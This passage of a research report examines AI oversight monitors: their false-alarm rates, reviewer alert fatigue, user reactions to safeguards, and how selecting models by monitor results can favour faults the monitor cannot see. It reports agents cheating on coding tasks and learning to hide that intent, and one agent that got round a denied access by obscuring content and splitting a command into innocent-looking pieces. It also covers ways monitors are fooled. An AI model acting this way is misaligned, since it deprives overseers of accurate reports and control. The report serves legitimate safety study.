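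The false-alarm rates in the table are probably far higher than an operator would see on routine work. Many of the harmless responses answer requests that were harmful or meant to tempt the model. Some labels are also debatable. For harmful questions, the researchers labelled as harmless whichever of two answers human raters preferred, and that answer may still be harmful. The four monitors are also old and fairly cheap models.

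A monitor can be trained to miss less without raising more false alarms. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to spot insecure code cut its misses on that task from 15% to under 1% and its false alarms from 40% to 3%. However, the trained monitor missed 90% of the cases where a model gamed a coding task, up from 43% before training.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) is also relevant to rejected ideas and quoted threats, though its monitors look for misuse and read an agent's visible messages rather than its private reasoning. The researchers generated about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In some, a user leads the agent towards a harmful goal through a series of innocent-looking requests. The researchers then made copies of these transcripts in which the agent refuses at some point.

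Monitors were told to judge either the intent of the whole conversation or what the agent was doing at that moment. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors judging intent flagged 82–99% of the transcripts with nearly every model tested. They typically gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 to 9.3 out of 10. Monitors judging actions did better but still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts with most models, because they reacted to earlier steps.

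So a monitor can treat an agent's rejection of a harmful act as the act itself. An operator might still want these flags, since the user wanted something harmful. The study also includes no cases where the agent stops without explaining why, so it doesn't show that a silent refusal would have been flagged less often.

Pramod and colleagues also tested transcripts with quoted threats, in which an email or web page contains a malicious instruction that the agent either obeys or ignores. When they told the monitor, Google's Gemma 4, to judge the agent's intent, its results were close to guessing. Even at the strictest threshold, it flagged 63% of the transcripts in which the agent had ignored the threat. When they told it to judge the agent's actions instead, it caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. The transcripts were the same in both cases,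 so the false alarms came from asking the monitor to judge intent.

### False alarms without any reasoning to read

Some widely quoted false-alarm rates come from monitors that have no access to an agent's reasoning. For example, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) cites a finding that formal monitors, which check a log of actions against rules written in logic, flag 29.3% of harmless runs.

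In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues applied five general rules to recordings of GPT-4o agents. At least one rule fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 38%. The rules apply to the agent's tool calls, so the result doesn't show whether agents that write longer reasoning are flagged more often.

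It does show how missing information can cause false alarms. A typical rule forbids payments without an earlier approval, but the recordings never include approvals, so the rule flags every payment. As a result, the monitor flagged 79% of harmless banking runs and only 11% of harmless travel runs. An approval in the log prevents such a flag, much as an innocent explanation might prevent one from a reasoning monitor, but it can also hide real harm. In a separate set of recorded attacks, one agent confirmed a deletion before carrying it out, and the rule against unapproved deletions didn't flag it.

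Such explanations are also easy to fake. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a more specific rule that checks where the details of an action, such as the payee's name, came from. When they planted a single line in the log, a simple version of this check missed 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by accepting a detail only if the agent had actually looked it up, which caused no extra false alarms. A reasoning monitor could similarly check an agent's explanation against its actions.

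The classifier in Claude Code, which doesn't see the agent's own messages, has a much lower false-alarm rate. On 10,000 real actions, its quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% and the full process only 0.4%, according to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's results. The second check therefore cleared about 95% of the first check's false alarms. A monitor can evidently clear a lot of harmless work by examining it for longer, even without reading the agent's explanations.

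These percentages are per action, not per task. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of actions, an agent that took 50 actions per task would have at least one on about 18% of its harmless tasks, even if it wrote little.

The rate of wrongly blocked actions also depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the same classifier on tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the agent's permission extended. The classifier wrongly blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions, or 19.8%, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper. This rate is about fifty times the rate on ordinary work. The classifier also missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own figures, partly because it didn't check file edits.

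The classifier never saw the agent's reasoning, so this test can't show whether seeing it would have helped with these ambiguous tasks or given the classifier more to misread.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could record harmless runs and rewrite only the reasoning, leaving every action and final answer unchanged. The versions might include full reasoning, condensed reasoning, full reasoning without any mention of rejected ideas, and no reasoning. The same monitor would judge every version at the same threshold. Repeating this with harmful runs would show whether a version with fewer false alarms also led to more misses.

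Comparing long and short runs from everyday use would be less informative, because agents tend to write more when a task is hard. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more wrong answers in ordinary samples from one small model (correlation −0.25), but that the relationship almost disappeared when comparing long and short versions of the same plan. The paper measured accuracy rather than flags, but the same problem could affect monitoring logs. An agent working on a hard security problem may write a lot and also take risky-looking actions, and it could be flagged for the actions rather than for how much it wrote.

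The version without reasoning would matter as much as the long one, because a monitor might treat missing reasoning as suspicious, especially if the monitor's instructions say to expect an explanation for sensitive actions. That would contradict the assumption behind the first step in the argument, that a monitor with less to read has less to object to. None of the studies above measures whether monitors react this way. If they do, an operator could cause terse agents to be flagged more often just by rewording the monitor's instructions.

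## How do reviewers and users respond to false alarms?

A false alarm favours terse agents only if somebody responds by switching to a different agent. It is usually easier for a reviewer to skim the flag and move on, or for an operator to raise the monitor's threshold or switch it off, and the wordy agent then stays in use. Most of the evidence on how people react comes from other kinds of warning, such as drug alerts in hospitals and permission prompts in coding tools, but OpenAI has published some figures on a reasoning monitor in daily use.

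### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

Suppose one task in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful tasks and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million tasks, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct.

If each flag takes 10 minutes to check, reviewers spend almost 18 hours for every harmful task they find. A monitor that never missed a harmful task would barely reduce that time, since 99% of its flags would still be false. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% before half of the flags were correct.

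Suppose a monitor raises false alarms on 2% of a readable agent's harmless tasks and 1% of a terse agent's. Reviewers would have to check about 212 of the readable agent's flags to find one real problem, compared with about 106 of the terse agent's. They would notice that the readable agent gets twice as many flags, but hardly any of them would notice from experience that its flags are less reliable.

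These numbers depend on what the monitor is meant to detect. If harm were as common as monitor evasion in Zhang's coding sessions (around 2%), about two-thirds of the same monitor's flags would be correct. An operator looking for ordinary corner-cutting may therefore get mostly useful flags, while one looking for rare sabotage gets mostly false ones.

Even when a problem is fairly common, many flags can be false. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) trained a simple statistical detector on the wording of agents' messages in simulated customer-service work, to catch agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. When the detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false claims, but half of its flags were false alarms. Flagging only 5% of runs cut the share of false alarms to 28%, but caught only 51% of the false claims.

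About 7% of the runs in that comparison contained a false claim. If only one run in 10,000 did, about one flag in 750 would be correct, given the same error rates at the 10% setting. The detector looks for failures that an agent has covered up, not for dangerous behaviour, and it isn't a reasoning monitor.

Advani also tried language models as judges, which are more like reasoning monitors, and reports that the best one caught only 13% of false claims at the 10% setting. Comparing this with 72% is unfair, because nearly half the runs in the judges' sample seem to have contained false claims. Flagging a tenth of those runs couldn't catch much more than a fifth of the false claims. The judge still did badly, because its flags were right 58% of the time, while picking runs at random would have been right almost half the time.

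### What hospitals did about alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in people's attention to warnings when most of them prove false. Security teams that watch computer networks for intrusions face this problem because almost all traffic is harmless. Hospitals have measured it in detail because prescribing software can record every warning and what the doctor did next.

Doctors override a large share of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46% to 96%. Overriding a warning is often the right decision, but the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% in one study to 100% in another.

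Screening out trivial warnings may help. Primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals had screened their drug-interaction alerts to minimise unimportant ones. Clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts over three years, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* The study also examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode the most alerts, and judged 68% of those overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure.

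*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. Many of the overridden alerts may still have worked, because the doctors said they would act on them. The most common reason for an override, given in a third of cases, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27% the doctor said they would adjust the dose.

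*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Too many warnings at once might overload clinicians, or clinicians might gradually stop noticing a warning they have seen for months. The study used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013, covering about 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due a vaccine) and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them, but accepted almost none of the drug alerts.

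The records fit the overload explanation better. For each extra reminder that clinicians received per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Seeing more patients made no difference, and acceptance of six new reminders didn't fall over time. The study compared different clinicians and adjusted for how ill their patients were, but other differences between the clinicians might partly explain the lower acceptance.

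If people who review AI agents behave the same way, they would give each flag less attention when a task has several than when it has only one. Repeated flags for the same harmless habit would be especially bad. For example, if an agent keeps remarking that it could skip a test but never does, reviewers might learn to ignore the remark.

Hospitals with too many alerts often changed them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were judged clinically insignificant on later review. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. Another hospital surveyed its physicians about 35 types of alert and removed two that did little for patient safety, according to *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*.

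Removing a few types of alert can make a big difference. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* found that 11 of 1,500 types of interruptive alert accounted for nearly half of all overrides at one institution in the first six months of 2023. Sometimes staff switch the warnings off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track signs such as pulse and breathing, includes cases where people disabled alarms because nurses had previously been unable to keep up with them.

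Alert fatigue weakens the five-link argument in one way. If a tired reviewer dismisses each flag in 10 seconds, the terse agent's advantage in the earlier model nearly disappears. The readable agent then takes hardly any more time to supervise, because nobody is really supervising it. But evidence from hospitals can't show whether reviewers would rather replace the agent, because hospitals can't replace patients who set off many alerts.

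### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI runs a reasoning monitor on the coding agents that its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarises the company's March 2026 account of five months of this monitoring. The monitor, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full record of a session, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end. It gives suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, and people then review the ones that look problematic. Less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, goes unmonitored.

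Of tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 set off a moderate alert, and no real session set off the most severe kind. Many of the 1,000 came from staff trying to provoke bad behaviour as a test.

A thousand alerts in five months is six or seven a day. Even if each one took an hour to investigate, one or two people could handle them all.

The account gives no false-alarm rate. But if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert on no more than one session in 20,000, or 0.005%, so the false-alarm rate for these alerts can't be much higher than that, even if every one of them was false. A 1% rate would have produced at least 200,000 false alarms, and reviewing them at 10 minutes each would have kept nearly 40 people busy full time.

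This is the most direct evidence of how much work a reasoning monitor creates for reviewers, and the amount looks small. But the evidence has some large gaps. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the moderate alerts were correct, how many less serious alerts there were, or whether anyone spent time on the less serious ones. It also doesn't compare agents that write more with agents that write less.

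A low number of alerts could also mean that the monitor misses a lot. It flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees only report what they notice. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work.

The monitor's false alarms may not affect the programmers. The monitor reads each session after it ends and sends alerts to OpenAI's safety and security teams, so the programmers aren't interrupted and have no obvious reason to prefer a terser agent. Those teams could still object to an agent that generates too many alerts, but they are unlikely to object to six or seven a day.

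Tarre describes a case in which an agent was denied access to something and tried to get around the restriction by obscuring suspicious content and building a command in small pieces that each looked innocent. The reviewers' findings led OpenAI to rewrite the agent's instructions, which it found had encouraged this behaviour. Similar incidents then became less frequent but didn't stop.

### When the flag interrupts the user

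Flags are harder to ignore when they interrupt someone's work. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 shows how strongly users can react. Its safeguards were misuse classifiers, not reasoning monitors, so the case shows the problems interruptions cause but isn't evidence that monitors penalise agents for writing out their reasoning.

The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, including both correct flags and false alarms. Anthropic had made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release the newer model sooner, and it warned users that they would flag some harmless requests.

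Users differ widely around the average. Most requests about biology or chemistry went to the older model, so a biologist could encounter the safeguard throughout the day while an accountant might never see it.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. An agent that reads a lot could therefore be interrupted more often, even if it writes little. Attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking can also trigger the safeguard against distillation, so a user who pushes to see more of the reasoning might be switched to a different model.

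A false alarm can cost the user money. Anthropic still charges for a request if a classifier for biology, distillation or AI development blocks it before the model has written anything. It doesn't charge if the cybersecurity classifier blocks the request at that stage. According to the help page, the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and they apply where false alarms are rarest.

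The AI development safeguard caused the most anger. At launch, if a user asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 could give a deliberately weakened answer without saying so. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers, including some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, objected on social media within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in such an underhand way.

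Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, so that Opus 4.8 would openly answer flagged requests. It also told users to expect more false alarms while it refined its classifiers. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and raise very few false alarms. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

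The hidden safeguard caused the outcry, even though it affected only a tiny share of requests while the visible ones affected up to 5% of sessions. Users evidently wanted to know when they were being interrupted, and didn't only care how often. The visible safeguards also drew some criticism. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

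On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). According to the post, the company includes a "safety margin", blocking some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. It had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

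Over the next two months Anthropic narrowed the safeguards. It rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model.

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, with roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic said the new model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. As in the hospitals, people complained about warnings and the organisation adjusted them.

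### Clicking "approve"

Users of Claude Code faced more frequent interruptions. Before August 2026, the tool by default asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. These prompts appear for harmless and dangerous commands alike, so they aren't flags, but to the user they are much like alarms from a monitor with a very high false-alarm rate.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Such high rates might only mean that nearly all the commands were fine, so the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more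 prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. People who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which might explain some of the decline during a session. But few testers noticed the dangerous command even early on.

Many real users turned off the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Users still cared what the agent did, and they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed.

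Most of these people got rid of the check and kept the agent. However, the figures only cover people who were still using Claude Code, so they can't show how many had quit because they were annoyed.

Anthropic's solution was *auto mode*, where the two-stage classifier described earlier decides whether an action can go ahead. The second stage removes most of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be quite different. Auto mode did better in the tester study, where it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but those commands were meant to be obviously dangerous.

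A false alarm in auto mode usually causes only a single retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. Anthropic's engineers point out that even the classifier's low rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem if each false alarm ended the session.

Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. Anthropic says about 10% of Gusto's sessions have since included a blocked action. It presents this as evidence that the classifier works without slowing legitimate tasks, but doesn't report how many of the blocks were correct. Anthropic also found that business users who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although the keenest users may have been the first to adopt it.

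Anthropic hides the agent's messages from this classifier partly so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already approved something. The engineers tried a version that included the agent's messages and tool outputs, but it did worse on cases where agents had gone too far. They think the agent's description of events may have influenced the verdict.

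That result fits poorly with the rival view that explanations help honest agents avoid suspicion, because here the explanations may have helped agents that should have been stopped. But the engineers added the messages and the tool output together, so we can't tell from the test which caused the problem. They also don't report a false-alarm rate for that version, so it may have raised fewer false alarms as well.

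### Have false alarms made people switch?

Complaints about Fable 5 are easy to find, but they don't show that any users left. The closest thing to a report of switching is from Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models. He told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His account is second-hand and includes no numbers, and people who use a routing service are probably more willing than most to switch models.

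In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the economist Ara Kharazian used purchases tracked by the company, which helps businesses manage their spending. A month after the launch, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, accounted for 25% of the tokens bought from OpenAI. The data doesn't show why businesses made these choices.

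Kharazian attributes the gap to price, since Fable 5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. False alarms may also have put some customers off, but the data can't separate the two effects. Fallbacks to Opus would also have slightly lowered the figure for Fable 5, because those answers count as use of Opus. They affected fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, so they can't explain much of the gap.

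Businesses don't seem to have abandoned Anthropic. The share of American businesses paying for its models rose by 1.1 percentage points in July to 43.5%, while OpenAI's rose by 0.2 points to 39.7%. Anthropic's share rose again in August, to 43.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

A lack of alternatives doesn't explain this. In May, Ramp (2026) reported that 52% of the customers using Anthropic or OpenAI used both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor. A business using both could have moved some of its work to OpenAI after too many interruptions and still counted as an Anthropic customer, so the share of businesses paying Anthropic wouldn't show the change.

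Employers also make some of the decisions about which models their staff use. Ramp heard from businesses that had set company-wide defaults to reduce the use of the most advanced models, because cheaper ones were good enough. Such a policy would change which model employees use whether or not they had seen false alarms, and even those who saw them every day might have no say in the choice.

Anthropic could probably find out how many users switch models because of a false alarm by comparing what people do after one with what similar users do without one. It would have to read its logs carefully, because after a fallback in the Claude apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. A user who did nothing would therefore look the same as one who decided to switch.

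## Does choosing models by monitor results favour problems the monitor cannot see?

Before releasing a model, developers can run a reasoning monitor over several versions, fix the problems it flags and release the version with the fewest flags. If some faults don't show in a model's written reasoning, this process may leave them in place while removing the ones that do.

### Schulz's argument

In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) distinguishes two ways monitors could make models harder to oversee. The better-known one is training pressure, where a model may learn to leave out reasoning that lowers its score.

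Schulz argues that a monitor creates selection pressure even when nobody trains a model against it. Developers patch the problems it finds, use its results to choose training methods and architectures, and suppress outputs that it flags. These steps leave in place any misalignment (goals or habits that the developers don't want) that the monitor misses, so undetected misalignment makes up a larger share of what remains.

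The paper makes this argument in one paragraph, without numbers or experiments, but OpenAI has described a real case. While it was training a frontier model, its monitor found bugs that let the model cheat on coding tasks. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers patched only the bugs the monitor flagged, so further training could have reinforced any cheating it missed. They thought this pressure towards undetected cheating was very small and had found no evidence that it had any effect.

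Their monitor caught 95% of instances of two widespread cheats, which left few for training to reinforce. However, that figure covers only cheats the researchers knew about.

### Why filtering differs from training

The researcher Matt MacDermott made the case for filtering in a 2025 post. Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, and only 10% of them produce an aligned model, one that has the goals its developers intended. The developer also has a test that correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 aligned models pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A candidate that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%.

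Now suppose the developer penalises the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change can make a misaligned model pass without making it aligned. Training makes small changes that improve the score, so it will probably make that change long before it makes the model aligned. The developer then has a model that passes but still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

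MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. If you stop strangers in the street and ask them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if you first put up a poster round the corner announcing the sentence and a large prize, people can look up the translation before they reach you.

The calculation for filtering is an application of Bayes' rule:

*odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models).*

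In the example, the odds that a model is aligned rise from 1:9 to 1:1, because aligned models pass nine times as often as misaligned ones. The result is much worse if aligned candidates are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are aligned and they pass only twice as often, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. MacDermott also gives this case and accepts that filtering would achieve little in it.

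Some experimental evidence supports the distinction. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that training an agent against a monitor could teach it to hide its intention to cheat without stopping the cheating. They also had agents attempt each coding task up to 32 times and kept the first attempt that the same monitor accepted. From about a quarter of the way through training, the agent trained against the monitor cheated in a growing share of its accepted attempts, while the rate stayed low for an agent trained without the monitor.

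Midway through training, filtering often left no answer to use, because the monitor rejected all 32 of the second agent's attempts. Early on, training against the monitor worked better than filtering, producing more honest solutions with no more cheating. The experiment also differs from a laboratory's choice of what to release, which filters whole models rather than one model's answers.

### Where the line blurs

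A published reply to MacDermott accepts Bayes' rule but denies that filtering with a test is always better than training on it. Training makes the test less informative, but it may also produce more aligned models. If training on MacDermott's test made it useless but raised the share of aligned candidates from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than with filtering, which gives 50%. The reply suggests this could happen if developers use the test early, while they can still shape a model's values, rather than late, when the model may only learn to pass.

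It also argues that no model is fully independent of alignment tests, because ordinary training already rewards some of the behaviour they check for. The choice is therefore how much training and testing overlap.

MacDermott's 50% also assumes that each candidate is an independent draw. According to the reply, this is very unrealistic, because the same community comes up with all the ideas and they may share the same mistake. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none do. If the first candidate passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work, so a candidate that passes after one failure has only a 10% chance, and one that passes after two has about a 1% chance. A developer who ignores the failures and keeps trying until something passes will always end up with a model that passed,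 but will be no more likely to have an aligned one than at the start.

Cost makes this worse. Only 18% of the candidates in MacDermott's example pass, so a developer would have to train five or six models on average to get one that does. In the future scenario described in the reply, each training run costs $10 billion, and few organisations would discard several models at that price. Comparing saved versions of one model from a single run is far cheaper, but those versions share most of their training history and so are far from independent.

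### A hundred candidates

Schulz and MacDermott can both be right. In an invented example, a laboratory has 100 candidate models, of which 60 are sound, 20 have faults that show in their written reasoning, and 20 have faults that do not. The monitor passes most of the sound models, few of those whose faults show, and many of those whose faults do not.

| Candidates | Before filtering | Pass rate | After filtering |
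|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| Visible fault | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Silent fault | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| All | 100 | 73% | 73 |

Filtering helps, as MacDermott argues, because it lowers the share of faulty models among the candidates from 40% to 22%. But the share of faults that are silent rises from half to seven eighths, as Schulz predicts.

A model picked at random from the 73 has a 19% chance of a silent fault, compared with 20% before filtering. Nearly all the improvement comes from removing visible faults. The laboratory could easily be misled, because its monitor will find almost nothing wrong with the remaining models even though more than a fifth of them are faulty.

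False alarms could increase the chance of picking a model with a silent fault. If the monitor passed only 80% of the sound candidates, the laboratory would be left with 48 sound models, 2 with visible faults and 14 with silent ones. The chance of picking one with a silent fault would be 22%, higher than before filtering. In this example, filtering raises that chance whenever the monitor passes fewer than 90% of the sound models.

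Filtering could also favour terse agents among the sound models, but only if longer reasoning draws more false alarms on harmless work, which nobody has established. Suppose half of the 60 sound models write at length and pass 92% of the time, and the other half write little and pass 98% of the time. Terse agents' share of the sound models would rise from 50% to just under 52%. If the laboratory based each new set of candidates on the survivors of the last, their share would reach about 58% after five rounds.

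How much this selection matters depends largely on how many silent faults there are to begin with and how serious they can be. Schulz proposes testing what a model can do when it can't write out its reasoning. If it can't plan anything catastrophic without writing, its silent faults are limited to harms that take little thought, and the monitor has a chance of catching the rest.

### Fixing and retesting

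A laboratory usually tests a model, changes something, and tests again, rather than testing its candidates once and picking the best. This repetition makes filtering more like training.

Luck is part of the reason. In the example, a model with a visible fault has a 10% chance of passing. Suppose developers make ten slightly different versions that all keep the fault, each with an independent 10% chance. The chance that at least one passes is 65%. A sound model is almost certain to pass at least once in ten tries, so sound models are about 1.5 times as likely to pass as models with visible faults, down from 9.5 times. Searching for a version that passes has weakened the test, even though nobody has trained on it.

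Developers also choose changes in response to the monitor's results. A change may fix the fault, or only remove the sign of it that the monitor detected. Developers who keep whichever change gives a clean result can't tell from that result alone which has happened. The more rounds they go through, and the more closely each change responds to the last result, the more the process resembles training against the monitor.

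*nostalgebraist's Shortform* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4. The report described running the same tests on many versions of the model saved during training and using the results to guide that training. The released model might then be the first version to pass by luck, and might still behave badly on similar tests that were not in the set.

One of the safety report's co-authors replied that the assessment was mostly a search for new ways to make the model misbehave, which is harder to overfit than a fixed list of tests, but conceded that "many of the same dynamics ultimately apply". Another said that the team hadn't deliberately set any test aside until the end, although it gave less weight to tests that had strongly influenced training. This co-author also thought that testing many versions helped, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped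 up in at least one. The tests covered the model's behaviour in general, not just its written reasoning.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was over how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a problem.

The usual safeguard is to hold some tests in reserve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of fault, such as deception, out of small models. For each fault, the agents tried one method after another and saw the scores on three to five tests, but they never saw a further test that the researchers held back.

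For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden test. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains didn't carry over. Repeated testing can therefore produce real improvements if the tests are varied enough. The researchers used the hidden test to decide which method to study further, so they ran separate audits as a final check and didn't use those results to select anything. The chosen methods did better on these audits in almost every case.

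This is encouraging, but the scored tests measured behaviour and did not include a reasoning monitor. The hidden tests also covered the same ten known faults, so they couldn't show whether the process had left behind any others.

A monitor kept in reserve as a test can also get worse when nobody trains on it. Aether Research reports this in *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on coding tasks where cheating was easy, and penalised it when one monitor flagged its work as suspicious. They kept other monitors in reserve, including language models and probes that check a network's activations for signs of deception.

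Training against a probe weakened all the language-model monitors. Training against a strong language-model monitor seemed to make most of the other monitors better at spotting cheating. The researchers couldn't have predicted whether training against a probe would weaken or strengthen the language-model monitors, or the reverse. The experiments used only one model and one set of tasks, and many of the estimates are very uncertain.

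In one of their runs, the model learned to fool a weak monitor, and a strong monitor held in reserve, which read both the model's reasoning and its answers, became worse at telling cheating from honest work. At the start, the strong monitor would have rated a random cheating attempt as more suspicious than a random honest one 99.6% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 81%, mainly because honest work had started to look suspicious too, which can cause false alarms.

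Laboratories could run their reserve tests several times during training to catch this kind of decline. But the researchers warn that laboratories can easily end up working to improve the model's score on those tests, which would then no longer be held in reserve.

### When training makes faults silent

Developers sometimes train on written reasoning by accident. OpenAI discovered in 2026 that it had graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training, despite a policy against this. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

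Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought more than once. The post warns that if developers use the affected models' reasoning to begin training later models, the later models could partly inherit any habit of hiding things. A laboratory that believes it is only filtering models by monitor results could therefore be building on a model that was trained to make its reasoning look harmless.

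The danger in grading a model's reasoning comes from conflict between the reward for the reasoning and the reward for the task, according to a study by Kaufmann and colleagues cited in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026). If a model can only score well by cheating, and is penalised for writing about cheating, it can't earn both rewards while being open about what it is doing. It can if the second reward is for something harmless, such as writing in capital letters. In the study's experiments, monitorability fell when the rewards conflicted and held up when they didn't. The conflicting rewards were also harder to train for, which may explain why some earlier studies found no harm.

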